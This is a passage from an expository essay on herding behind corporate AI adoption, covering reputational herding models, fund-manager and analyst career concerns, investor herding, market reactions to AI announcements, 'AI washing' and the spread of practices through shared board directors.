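Observers can also work out that Ben would have bought whatever his trial showed, so they learn nothing from his purchase and leave their opinion of him at 50%, whether the system works or fails. He still copies, because 50% is better than 33%. Anna's reputation depends on the outcome, because her choice revealed her evidence. She ends at 62% if the system works and 29% if it fails.

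Ben protects his career at his insurer's expense. Suppose a working system earns an insurer $8 million and a failed one loses it $10 million. Anna's good trial put the chance of success at 65%, so her purchase was worth $1.7 million on average. Ben's purchase has an even chance of success, so it loses $1 million on average. An owner who had his information and cared only about profit would have declined. As in a cascade, every later manager would face Ben's problem, and a whole industry could end up buying because of Anna's trial.

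Like the cascade model, this model can also produce shared caution. If Anna stays out after a bad trial, Ben stays out even when his own trial went well, because buying alone would again leave him at 33% on average. Shared caution may be even safer in practice than in the model, because Scharfstein and Stein assume that everyone finds out how the investment would have turned out. If no insurer buys the system, nobody learns that it would have worked, so nobody can hold the missed success against a manager.

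In the table, missing a success alone hurts a manager's reputation exactly as much as failing alone. The two differ if observers think that able managers almost never reject a system that works but quite often accept one that doesn't. Suppose able managers get a good result for 95% of the systems that work and 40% of those that don't, while less able managers get one 67.5% of the time in either case. Failing alone then leaves Ben at 17%, missing a success alone leaves him at 6%, and failing together with Anna barely hurts him, leaving him at 48%. A manager who believes that observers think this way has much more to fear from staying out of a boom than from joining one that ends badly. Staying out is a risk to him only if somebody else goes ahead, because observers learn what he passed up only from Anna's success.

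### Does the argument need able managers to think alike?

Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers with independent evidence would not herd. Ten years later, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this holds only in a special case. In the example above, that case is a system with exactly even odds, where independent trials leave Ben indifferent between following his own bad result and following Anna.

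Now suppose the system starts with a 60% chance of working and the trials are still independent. Anna buys and Ben's trial goes badly, so the two results cancel and the chance returns to 60%. Because the trials are independent, observers put the chance that a manager is skilled at 62% if the manager turns out to be right and 29% if wrong, whatever the other manager did. Ben can expect a rating of 48% if he buys and 42% if he stays out, so he buys, because the system is more likely to work than not. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with enough managers deciding in turn, this kind of herding is certain to start eventually, whatever the starting odds.

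Herding works here as it does in a cascade, except that Ben ignores the size of the stakes. A firm in a cascade compares the profit from a success with the loss from a failure. A manager who cares only about being right will back a system with a 60% chance of working even if a failure would cost his firm several times what a success would earn. Ignoring the stakes can also help. When a success pays well enough, as in Chari and Kehoe's model, one visible investment is enough to make later investors ignore their own evidence. A manager judged on forecasting may instead follow his own trial when the odds are even, and the next firm can learn from his choice.

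Correlated evidence still matters because managers who want to be right then also face a penalty for disagreeing. Ottaviani and Sørensen identify situations in which herding occurs only if evidence is correlated. In one, the managers' projects are unrelated, so Anna's choice doesn't help predict whether Ben's project will work. Ottaviani and Sørensen find it hard to see why able managers' evidence would be correlated in that case.

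Another case is when managers have some private knowledge of their own ability. In the example with even odds, Ben might have private reasons to rate himself above the average 50%. If able managers' evidence is independent, he acts on his own bad trial once he thinks he is more than about 55% likely to be able. If able managers make the same mistakes, that threshold rises to 67%. Between those two figures, he copies only because the blame would be shared. But once confident managers start to disagree with their predecessors, some weaker ones do so too, just to look confident, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

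### What it costs a fund manager to be different

Fund management is a good place to look for these incentives because a fund's returns and approximate holdings are public. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison followed 453 managers who ran American growth or growth-and-income funds at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he or she lost the fund and then either disappeared from the records or ended up managing less money. This happened to 15.5% of managers in an average year, though some of them will have left by choice.

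Poor returns raised the risk of termination more for young managers than for older ones. Trailing the average by ten percentage points raised the chance of termination by about 7 points for a 44-year-old, the average age, and by 14 points for a 34-year-old. Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers with similar returns to see whether unusual choices also raised the risk. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, a mix of industries one standard deviation more unusual than the average raised the chance of termination by 4.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for a 45-year-old. The estimates also suggest that unconventional choices raised the risk by about 2 points for young managers who beat the market, but that result could be due to chance.

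The best-known case in their account is Jeff Vinik, who left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996. The press had criticised him for buying heavily into technology shares in 1995, when Magellan beat 80% of growth funds, and then for moving into cash and bonds. He trailed the market in 1996, but the *New York Times* concluded that his methods had hurt him more than his returns had.

Younger managers behaved as if they knew about the penalty. A manager ten years younger than average held a portfolio that was 11% closer to the typical industry mix, and 11% to 12% closer to the typical fund on two measures of risk. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's theory and is hard to reconcile with a rival theory by Prendergast and Stole, in which young managers take bold positions to show that they trust their own information. It does not prove that young managers discarded good ideas, because they may have had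 fewer. Fund companies also have a reason to object to unusual portfolios that is unrelated to judging ability, since a company that sells a "growth" fund has promised its customers a certain style.

Fund companies also gain by blaming a manager for bad returns. Chevalier and Ellison estimate that customers reacted only about half as strongly as usual to a fund's bad returns when the fund had changed its manager.

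Share analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings, face similar pressure. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus. Chevalier and Ellison, citing an earlier version of that study, add that young analysts tend to publish after their older colleagues, which lets them stay close to their colleagues' forecasts.

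Herding may depend on being new to a job as well as on being young. According to *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026), analysts herd strongly after they change employers, possibly because the new workplace is unfamiliar. Their accuracy did not change significantly overall, so the herding may have done their readers little harm.

Career risk also depends on the direction in which someone departs from the consensus. Hong and Kubik's *Analyzing the Analysts* found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make a good career move, such as to a prestigious brokerage. During the stock market mania that preceded the study, accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers and optimism mattered more. Brokerages sell shares and so benefit from optimistic analysts, which limits the parallel with a firm buying AI. Still,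 the finding suggests that career pressure does not always pull people towards the consensus. In a boom, being more enthusiastic than everyone else may be much less risky than being less enthusiastic.

### Does a good reputation free people to disagree?

Reputation and ability usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one makes people willing to depart from the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more common among analysts who had been accurate before, had more experience and worked for larger brokerages, and less common among those who covered many industries. Each of these patterns could reflect better information, more job security or both.

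*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) uses professional awards to separate the effect of reputation from that of ability, since an award immediately raises an analyst's reputation without changing their ability. The study compares how much winners' behaviour changed after the award with how much it changed among runners-up of similar ability. Winners herded less afterwards.

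In Yan's model, decision makers join the herd to avoid being "uniquely wrong", even though they know this makes them less likely to be right. The phrase comes from *Consequences of Winning*, the dissertation in which Yan first developed the idea. A high reputation weakens the motive to herd because it gives people more confidence in their own information and partly protects them if things turn out badly.

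The model also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, which helps distinguish career motives from learning. Someone who copies to learn should give less weight to agreement among people who share a source, as with the firms that all asked one chatbot. But someone protecting a reputation should copy more, because observers who expect experts to agree will take disagreement as a sign of incompetence. Yan reports that the overall results among analysts fit the career explanation.

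Other work on analysts' standing mostly supports the finding on reputation. Wei Chen, Lili Dai and Hun-Tong Tan found that more reputable analysts rely less on companies' own earnings guidance, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How reputation affects the quality of analysts' earnings forecasts*. But *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* (Lü, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) compared analysts who took third place in a ranking with those who just missed it and found that winning made analysts more optimistic, so some of what looks like independence after an award could be optimism.

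Graham (1999), in *Herding among Investment Newsletters*, found that newsletter writers with high reputations were more likely to follow the recommendation of Value Line, an investment advisory service. This is the opposite of Yan's finding on reputation. Low ability also made writers more likely to follow Value Line, as did correlated information, on which Graham and Yan agree.

The example of Anna and Ben offers one way to reconcile the two studies. Suppose observers are 95% sure that Ben is able and only 50% sure that Anna is. If he contradicts her, his reputation falls only to about 90% on average. If they are 95% sure of both, contradicting her lowers it to 49%, since one of them must be less able and observers can't tell which. So a strong reputation protects Ben when he contradicts someone with a weaker one, but he has much to lose by contradicting an equal. Value Line may have been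 such an equal for Graham's best-regarded newsletters, whereas Yan's award winners had just risen above most of their peers. This is a conjecture that neither study tests. If Ben were instead an unknown rated at 50%, contradicting an Anna rated at 95% would lower his reputation to about 5%.

### From fund managers to chief executives

An executive deciding how fast to adopt AI is in a similar position to these fund managers and analysts. Directors and investors cannot observe an executive's ability directly, so they infer it from decisions and results, and they can see which rivals have announced AI projects. If the evidence also applies to executives, the pressure to copy others should be strongest for those who are new to the job or have no track record, and for those whose rivals include an admired early adopter. No study of analysts or fund managers establishes that it does apply, and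 three differences could change the result.

AI projects take longer to judge. Chevalier and Ellison could match a year's returns with a dismissal in the same year, but a company may need several years to find out whether rebuilding its claims department around AI was wise, and by then the chief executive may have left. In the model, reputation matters no less when results come late, because until then observers must rely mostly on whether the choices agree. Before anyone knows whether the system works, observers who take the choices at face value already put Ben at 60% if he agreed with Anna and at 33% if he did not.

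AI projects are also harder to compare than growth funds, which all have the same market to beat and a published average to stray from. One insurer may use AI to read medical bills and another to answer the phone, and success at one is weak evidence about the other. This is close to the case of unrelated projects, in which Ottaviani and Sørensen find no herding unless observers still expect able managers' evidence to match. On that reasoning, career pressure to copy others should be weaker for specialised uses of AI than for a standard product that every firm in an industry could buy. But an executive can satisfy observers who only ask whether the company "is doing AI" with a project of almost any size, which would produce many announcements and much less deployment.

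The third difference is the board. Chevalier and Ellison left out funds run by teams because they often could not tell who was in charge, and the same difficulty arises when a chief executive proposes an AI programme and directors approve it. An executive with the board's approval can share the blame with directors if the programme fails, and so may have less need to copy rivals for protection. But directors have reputations too, and a board that wants to protect them may ask for precedents before it approves anything unusual, including a decision to wait.

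The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model care only about reputation, but many executives also own shares in their company. Todd Zenger, the editor of *Strategy Science*, writes in his summary of Yan's paper in the journal that reputational herding arises when clear pay for performance is absent. A small stake may not be enough to prevent it. If Ben owned 1% of his insurer, buying the claims system against his own evidence would cost him $10,000 on average, while staying out would lower his reputation by 17 points. He would still buy if being known as able rather than less able were worth more than $60,000 to him over the rest of his career. For a purchase a hundred times larger, the threshold would be $6 million. Ownership should therefore restrain executives more over a company-wide commitment than over the modest contracts that make up most early adoption, provided that the share price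 reflects the value of the investment and not the enthusiasm of funds that are copying one another.

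## How investors copy each other and press firms to follow

Owning shares gives an executive a reason to reject a bad AI project only if the project would lower the share price. When fund managers buy shares in AI companies because other funds are buying, the price may rise instead. This herding could speed up deployment if funds buy the same shares, their buying raises prices, and executives treat the higher prices as guidance on what to build or as a chance to raise money cheaply.

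### Do funds buy what other funds buy?

Much of the research on this question uses a measure from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. For each stock in each quarter, they counted the money managers who had added to their holding and those who had cut it:

H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of buyers, S is the number of sellers, and p is the proportion of buyers across all stocks that quarter. AF adjusts for chance and is the average gap between a stock's proportion of buyers and p that would occur if managers decided independently.

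Suppose p, the normal proportion of buyers, is 0.5, and ten managers trade a stock, seven buying and three selling. The proportion of buyers is 20 percentage points above normal. If the ten managers had decided by tossing coins, the proportion would have differed from 50% by 12.3 points on average, so the stock scores the remaining 7.7%. If a hundred managers traded it and seventy bought, the average difference due to chance would be only 4 points and the score would be 16%. A stock with five buyers and five sellers scores below zero, and the scores average zero when nobody herds.

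Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 341 managers who ran 769 American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. The average score was 2.7%, lower than they had expected. It was 6.1% for the smallest companies and 1.6% for the largest, where these managers did most of their trading. Technology shares showed no unusual herding. The scores understate herding when few managers trade a stock, because the allowance for luck cancels much of the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If managers leaned 60 to 40 towards buying or selling in every stock, and ten of them traded each one, the average score would be about 2.4%.

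Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices*, found an average herding level of 3.4% among nearly all American mutual funds from 1975 to 1994. For every hundred funds that traded a stock, about three more were on the same side than if they had traded independently. The average was 4.0% for aggressive growth funds and 1.6% for growth-and-income funds. The future earnings of the companies that growth funds buy are hard to forecast, as are those of most companies that sell AI.

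A high score does not show that funds copied each other. If five funds buy a chip maker's shares because they have all read its record results, the stock scores the same as if one fund had bought and four had followed. Both studies also used quarterly snapshots of holdings, which do not record which fund traded first. The measure can also miss herding. If every fund buys shares across the whole market, as could happen in an AI boom, p rises along with the proportion of buyers in each stock, and the scores stay near zero.

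Sias (2004), in *Institutional Herding*, dealt with part of the timing problem by comparing institutions' trades in one quarter with those in the quarter before. Institutions tended to buy what institutions had bought the previous quarter, partly because they were continuing their own purchases and partly because they were following one another. Little of this came from chasing rising prices. Sias thinks institutions are most likely inferring information from each other's trades. This is the learning motive behind informational cascades, and it can be reasonable.

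Analysts help determine which companies funds consider. Hayagreeva Rao, Henrich Greve and Gerald Davis found in *Fool's Gold* (2001) that analysts were more likely to start covering a Nasdaq company when other analysts had recently done so. Those who joined such a wave tended to overestimate the company's profits and were more likely to drop it later. The overestimates are stronger evidence of harmful copying than the fund scores, because analysts who had all responded to the same good news would have had less reason to be disappointed afterwards.

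### What crowding does to prices

Wermers found that the stocks that funds bought most heavily together beat those they sold together by 4% over the next six months, with no later reversal. If copying had distorted prices, the stocks bought together should have risen and then fallen back. The result therefore suggests that the funds knew something and that their trading moved prices towards the right level sooner. The difference came mainly from small companies, and in the second half of the period studied only small companies showed it clearly.

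Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2011), in *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*, explain how herding could temporarily push prices up even when it makes them wrong. Their model has fund managers who care about profit and looking skilled, traders who care only about profit, and dealers with enough market power to charge the most a buyer will pay.

In a simple example, a share will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing. Each trader's private information is right 70% of the time, and an earlier purchase has put the chance of $1 at 70%. A fund manager whose own information is also favorable now values the share at 84 cents. Buying also makes her look skilled, because it agrees with what another manager did, and in this example that is worth 5 cents to her. The dealer therefore charges her 89 cents. If another manager with favorable information comes next, the same reasoning takes the price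 to 98 cents. A manager with unfavorable information doesn't sell, because selling would make her look less skilled, so her information doesn't lower the price.

The price is therefore likely to keep rising while most traders are fund managers. But on the evidence available when the first manager bought, the share was worth only 84 cents, so she loses 5 cents on average if she holds it to the end. Traders who want only profit refuse to buy at such prices and sell when their information is bad. If there are enough of them, the short-run rise disappears.

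The same three economists looked for the later fall in data on American institutions from 1983 to 2004. In *Institutional Trade Persistence and Long-Term Equity Returns* (2011), they compared shares that institutions had bought for at least three quarters in a row with shares they had sold for as long. After adjusting for risk, the sold shares outperformed the bought ones by 0.15 to 0.22 percentage points a month over holding periods of two years or more. The gap came from the smallest third of companies. It was larger after 1994 and not statistically significant before then. Dasgupta and colleagues could not establish that career worries caused the gap, because institutions might have been trading on stale news or against better-informed company insiders.

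This evidence is hard to apply to an AI boom led by some of the world's largest companies, because herding scores and later reversals are both greatest among small companies, which few analysts follow closely. Going by this evidence, fund managers who copy one another are more likely to misprice a small software firm that has just started working on AI than to misprice Microsoft.

### How executives respond to share prices

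Executives watch other companies' share prices as well as their own. In *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2019) tested whether executives also respond to mistaken prices. They used price falls unrelated to companies' performance. When customers withdraw large sums from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, which temporarily pushes prices down. Firms invested significantly less when their competitors' shares fell for this reason.

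An early draft of the study, *Real Misvaluation Externalities* (2015), covered American firms from 1996 to 2011. To exclude sales that reflected a fund manager's low opinion of a company, the draft used the sales each fund would have made if it had kept the same mix of shares. A typical fall in competitors' share prices from such selling led the average firm to cut its investment in fixed assets by about 5%.

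The draft includes a model of why a sensible executive would do this. Suppose an executive has a private estimate of how well a new investment would pay, and the share price is an equally reliable second estimate. If neither is much better than a prior guess, the best forecast gives each of the three a weight of one third. A price fall of 30 points that is pure noise then lowers the forecast by 10 points. An executive with a fair idea of how much of the fall is noise would still lower the forecast by 7.5 points. Only an executive who could identify the noise exactly would ignore the fall.

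Other explanations for the cuts fit less well. The firms that cut back did not face higher borrowing costs, and their chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs. Companies with several divisions also moved money away from divisions whose competitors' shares were falling, which a company-wide shortage of cash would not explain. By the same logic, inflated share prices for AI companies would persuade other firms to invest too much in AI, but the test cannot confirm this because it covers only price falls caused by forced selling by funds.

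*Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies* (Cao, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence about AI investment. The study covers 48,181 earnings calls and press releases in which companies discussed plans to invest in AI, and measures how the share price moved in the five days around each one. Morck (2024), in a discussion of the study, puts the number of companies at 4,568. Companies that got a better reaction increased their AI job advertisements more between the year before the announcement and the year after. A reaction one standard deviation better than average was associated with an extra increase equal to about 9% of the mean increase.

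Nearly half of the announcements drew a negative reaction, and the link was stronger in those cases. Companies that cut back after a bad reaction later had better profits and share returns than those that carried on. Investors therefore slowed some AI projects, apparently with good reason. The 2026 version, *Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies*, adds that firms act on this feedback more when they face greater uncertainty.

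Investors' reactions may contain useful information on average, even though executives can't filter out the errors. Companies did not change their own AI plans in response to the market's reaction to a competitor's, although they did so for environmental investment. This would limit how far a mistake spreads. If investors react well to an insurer's chatbot, that insurer may expand it without prompting other insurers to do the same. But the announcements studied date from before 2020, when AI was a much smaller part of what investors discussed.

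### Changing the label to attract money

A high share price also makes it cheaper to raise money. A company that investors value at $100 million must sell a 16.7% stake to raise $20 million. If its share price rises by 74%, it needs to sell only 10.3%. According to work by Campello and Graham cited in the Dessaint draft, high share prices during the technology boom of the 1990s made it easier even for companies outside technology to raise money, which affected how much they invested.

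In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names, such as those ending in ".com", during the dot-com boom in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% beyond what the market's movements would predict. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot. After the crash, Cooper, Rau and other colleagues found that companies gained by removing the internet label from their names. The companies were mostly small, but in both studies investors paid more for shares when a company made a name change that cost it almost nothing.

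Investors seem to have been more discerning about early AI claims. Basnet, Elias and colleagues, in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, read the business descriptions that Russell 3000 companies filed with the American securities regulator from 2005 to 2018. They classed each mention of AI as a concrete plan (about 60% of them), a vague hope or irrelevant. A company's market value, relative to its assets, rose after it first disclosed a concrete plan, while vague mentions made no difference. Companies that disclosed no concrete plans lost value relative to competitors that did.

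The penalty for silence gives executives a reason to follow competitors into AI, but it does not necessarily reflect herding by investors. If a rival has found a cheaper way to handle claims, insurers without one are worth less. Basnet and colleagues also judged the plans by their wording, so a company that convincingly described a system that did not exist would count as having a concrete plan.

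Two recent papers examine whether companies attract more capital when their AI hiring resembles that of their peers. In *AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from ESCP Business School, resemblance alone did not reliably bring in more capital and may have brought in less. The result depended on whether a company already had employees trained in science and engineering and was near a centre of AI research. For a company that normally attracts $1 million of equity a year, following peers was associated with about $630,000 more if it had both, and about $510,000 less if it was near such a centre but lacked the technical staff.

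Masi and colleagues found these effects when they measured hiring by job advertisements, which investors can see. They found no gain when they instead measured the skills of existing employees. They conclude that investors respond to what a company visibly intends to do, if it looks capable of doing it.

*Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that shares three authors with the ESCP paper, also reports a gain of about $630,000 for companies able to absorb AI knowledge. But it finds that gain in data on existing employees, where the ESCP paper found none. The two papers therefore conflict on the evidence that would show whether investors reward appearances. They agree only that imitation benefits companies with the skills to make use of it.

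Neither result establishes that copying attracts money. A company that has just raised funding may use it to hire AI staff, and one preparing to sell shares may advertise for AI staff first. Companies can also have similar AI staff because they all need people who can use the same new tools. The ESCP paper is an unrefereed draft that gives neither the number of companies nor the years it covers.

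### Exaggerated claims

Exaggerating AI investment costs a company less than hiring. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) tests whether pressure from technologically stronger competitors leads companies to overstate their AI investment, a practice regulators call "AI washing". Such pressure could also have the opposite effect, because a company with a real advantage may prefer to hide it.

Ju ranked each company against its peers by how much it discussed its existing AI investments and by the proportion of its employees with AI skills. The score is the decile for talk minus the decile for staff, so a company in the ninth decile for talk and the fourth for staff scores plus five. To measure pressure, Ju compared competitors' accumulated research spending with the company's own, giving more weight to competitors with similar products.

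Companies under more pressure exaggerated more. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure raised the exaggeration score by 0.784, a modest effect equal to about 15% of the score's standard deviation. A further test used state tax credits that made research cheaper for a company's competitors but not for the company itself. The credits raised competitors' spending for reasons unrelated to the company's own plans, and the company still exaggerated more. On this evidence, pressure from competitors leads companies to invest in and deploy somewhat more AI, but it increases their disclosure about AI by more.

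Ju's measure can misjudge companies that buy their AI. A hospital that gets all its AI from outside suppliers may use a great deal of it while employing almost no AI specialists, so an honest account of its AI use would rank as exaggeration. Two other findings support the measure. Lawsuits over AI washing fell mostly on companies with high scores, and shares in the companies that exaggerated most did worse over the next one to two years than shares in those that understated their AI, apparently because investors had believed some of the exaggeration at first. That seems to conflict with the finding by Basnet and colleagues that investors ignore empty claims, though a claim can be both concrete and inflated.

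Ju found that the effect was stronger at companies whose shares trade easily and which can raise equity cheaply. This fits the idea that executives exaggerate to please investors. The effect was also stronger at both AI leaders and laggards. Leaders have less need to catch up, and Ju suggests they may exaggerate to discourage new competitors.

The US securities regulator, the SEC, has acted against the most obvious exaggerations about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia (USA) and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In 2025, the SEC charged the former chief executive of Nate, a shopping app. Masi and colleagues recount the allegation that he told investors AI fully automated the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines and Romania were completing them by hand.

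False claims also mislead competitors trying to learn from other firms. If three rivals each adopt an AI system after their own trial with 70% accuracy, the odds that it works are nearly 13 to 1. If one of the three falsely claimed to have adopted it, the odds should be about 5 to 1. Enforcement can discourage false claims, but not small, genuine projects that executives announce mainly for show.

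### The cloud companies' spending

The biggest AI investors include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power, and Meta, which builds mainly for its own products. Their executives have often defended the spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow.

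This can be sound reasoning. Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data centre. If demand for AI disappoints, it can use most of the equipment for its other services, so it loses only $3 billion. If demand is strong and the company hasn't built, it misses out on $12 billion of profit. Building is worthwhile if the chance of strong demand exceeds 3 / (3 + 12), or 20%, so a careful company might build even if it thought demand would probably disappoint. The threshold depends heavily on how much of the equipment it can reuse. If the chips would be nearly obsolete by then and the loss were $7 billion, the chance would have to exceed 37%.

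Competitors can affect both sides of this calculation. A company might see others building and conclude that demand is more likely. This is learning, but it can turn into a cascade if the others reasoned the same way. The company might also fear that customers it can't serve will go to a competitor and stay there, which raises the cost of not building. If four companies each build enough for 40% of the market, they will together have 60% more capacity than customers need, even if none of them copied another or misjudged demand. Part of the $12 billion each hopes to earn would come from the others.

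The companies do have private evidence of demand. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2025 that customers wanted more AI computing than the companies could supply. This favours the competitive explanation over herding, but not conclusively, since some of those customers may be buying AI because others are. Some demand also depends on suppliers' own money. If a chip maker buys a stake in an AI developer, which then spends the money on computers containing the chip maker's chips, the order is weak evidence of how many people want the developer's product.

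Shareholder pressure explains less of this spending than one might expect. Meta's shares fell by about 11% on 30 October 2025, the day after it raised its spending forecasts and reported a large tax charge. In January 2026 it forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for that year, compared with about $72 billion in 2025. Zuckerberg could ignore the market's reaction because he controls most of the votes. The companies that adjust their plans to the share price, as in the study by Cao and colleagues, may be mostly those whose executives cannot ignore the market.

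Lenders are now taking on more of the risk. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England warned that companies were increasingly using debt to pay for AI infrastructure. It judged AI companies' share prices to be stretched and said that a sharp fall could lead to losses on lending.

A company with large, steady profits can reasonably borrow to build something it will use for years, and lenders may be right to judge it a safe borrower. But lenders can also end up holding the same bonds without judging AI. A fund that tracks a bond index has to buy more of a company's debt as the company issues more, whatever the fund's managers think of the data centres. The losses that concerned the Bank could occur even if every cloud company had relied on its own evidence when deciding to build.

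## How practices and fears spread between boards

A board learns what other companies are doing partly through directors who also sit on other boards, a connection that researchers call a board interlock. For example, a retired banker who joins the boards of an insurer and a supermarket chain sees the management papers of both. Consultants, auditors and law firms also carry ideas between their clients. Managers prepare benchmarks that compare the company's spending with its competitors', and directors read the business press.

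A press report usually reveals only that a company acted, whereas a director from that company may know how the project turned out. *Informational Cascades in IT Adoption*, an article for technology managers, warns that early adopters have little reason to tell a competitor the truth, and that the payoff from a new system may take years to appear. Shared directors mostly avoid the problem of misleading competitors, because most connect companies in different industries. This also makes their experience less relevant, since a bank's results with AI are weak evidence about a supermarket's.

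A shared director can slow a rush to adopt AI as well as speed it up. If three companies each adopted an AI system after a good result in a trial with 70% accuracy, the odds that the system works are nearly 13 to 1. But if one of a board's directors knows that the third company's trial went badly and that it adopted only because the other two had, the odds fall to 7 to 3. Directors owe each company confidentiality, however, which limits what they can pass on.

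### What spreads through shared directors

Much of the early research concerned the poison pill, a takeover defence that typically lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder's stake passes a set level. Gerald Davis found in 1991 that companies were more likely to adopt a pill if they shared directors with companies that already had one. Pills are easy to copy because they work in much the same way in any industry.

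Haunschild (1993), in *Interorganizational imitation*, looked for the same pattern in acquisitions, a costlier decision. She studied 327 firms from 1981 to 1990 and found that managers imitated the acquisitions of other firms on whose boards they sat. The evidence for imitation held up when she tested rival explanations.

Backdated stock options offer cleaner evidence because companies kept the practice secret. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies picked a past day when the price had been low and falsely claimed to have granted the options then. Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, reasoned that hundreds of firms were unlikely to have invented this independently, and the firms could not have read about it in one another's announcements.

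A firm was more likely to start backdating stock options if one of its directors sat on the board of a firm that already did. The increase was about one third of the average likelihood, so if 6 in 100 firms would normally have started, a shared director would have raised that to about 8. Most firms with such a director still did not start. Directors' own interests also mattered, since a firm was more likely to start if its directors were receiving options at the same time.

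Shared advisers also had an effect. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread*, a study of companies' law firms, found that the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher when a company's law firm had another client that backdated, on top of the effects of shared directors and location. For a company with a 10% chance of backdating, that would mean a chance of about 15% to 17%. Bizjak and colleagues found that companies with the same auditor or in the same area also tended to take up the practice. Consultants who advise several companies on AI could have a similar influence. A shared director may add less to what a board already knows about AI, because companies announce their AI projects, whereas they hid backdating.

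### Influence or resemblance

Companies that share directors may behave alike for reasons other than the directors' influence. They may face the same circumstances, which would make their similar choices spurious herding. A company may also choose directors to suit a plan it already has. Suppose a hospital group decides to use AI for scheduling and then recruits a director from an airline that already does. A researcher would see the group adopt AI after gaining a tie to an adopter, but the decision to adopt would have led to the tie.

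To show that ties between boards spread a practice, a study needs ties that formed for reasons unrelated to the practice, and practices that reached the connected company from outside its industry. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry came close in research on poison pills. They counted how many of a director's fellow board members also served at companies in other industries that adopted pills. A pill at a fellow director's chemical company should have little to do with conditions in a retailer's industry, so this is a better test of influence. The test is imperfect because a company that expects a takeover bid may seek out directors who have dealt with one.

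The same study found that directors who adopted poison pills suffered in their later careers, especially when their companies had been performing well. This qualifies the theory of reputational herding, because a practice can be common among directors and still unpopular with the shareholders who elect them.

### Copying the habit of copying

A company can rarely copy the strategy of a company in another industry directly, but it can copy how that company makes decisions. Westphal, Seidel and Stewart (2001), in *Second-Order Imitation*, give the example of a drug company with a director from a cosmetics company. The drug company has no reason to match the cosmetics company's research budget. But if the cosmetics company sets its budget by looking at its competitors, the drug company may start to set its own by looking at other drug companies.

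Westphal and colleagues used company records and surveys from a large sample of the biggest American companies to test whether the habit of imitating competitors spreads through board ties. Firms were likely to imitate their competitors' strategies if they had board ties to companies in other industries that did the same. These firms were also likely to imitate their competitors' acquisitions and executive pay, so the habit spread from one kind of decision to others. Researchers who look only for identical policies would miss this influence.

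Managers usually imitate other companies through peer benchmarking. They collect figures on what competitors spend on research, marketing or production and adjust their own plans to match. Benchmarking does not by itself raise total spending. If five insurers plan to spend $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million on AI, and all of them move to the average, each spends $3 million and the total stays at $15 million.

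The total rises if boards worry only about spending too little. The two insurers below the average would increase their budgets to $3 million, and the two above it would keep theirs unchanged. The average would rise to $3.6 million, and if the three lowest spenders matched that the following year, it would rise to almost $4 million. If this continued, all five would eventually spend close to $5 million, the amount the most enthusiastic insurer chose at the start, even though none of them had learned anything about whether AI works.

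Most research on AI and board networks examines how investors see them rather than whether AI spreads through the networks. Hudson and Morgan (2024), in *Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity, and Firm Idiosyncratic Risk*, studied 1,736 American firms from 2010 to 2019. They measured how much of each firm's share-price movement came from its own circumstances rather than the market's, which is one sign of how uncertain investors are about the firm. They also measured the proportion of its board ties that reached other industries, and how far AI could affect jobs in its own industry. The last measure reflects the opportunity to use AI, so a firm could score highly without having adopted any.

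Exposure to AI and ties to other industries each went with lower risk. The benefit of such ties shrank as exposure rose, and in the most exposed industries, which contained about 9% of firms, the ties went with higher risk. Hudson and Morgan suggest that investors there see a varied board network as a sign that the company is straying from what it does well. But they estimate that a firm in these industries that went from having no outside ties to having only outside ties would see its risk rise by only about 1% of the average. Investors therefore give these boards little reason to change whom they listen to.

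### Fashions in information technology

Before AI, companies also adopted other technologies partly because they were in the news. Ping Wang (2010) studied companies that followed technology fashions, using a decade of press coverage and technology budgets for 109 large companies. Companies that the press linked to a fashionable technology did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term.

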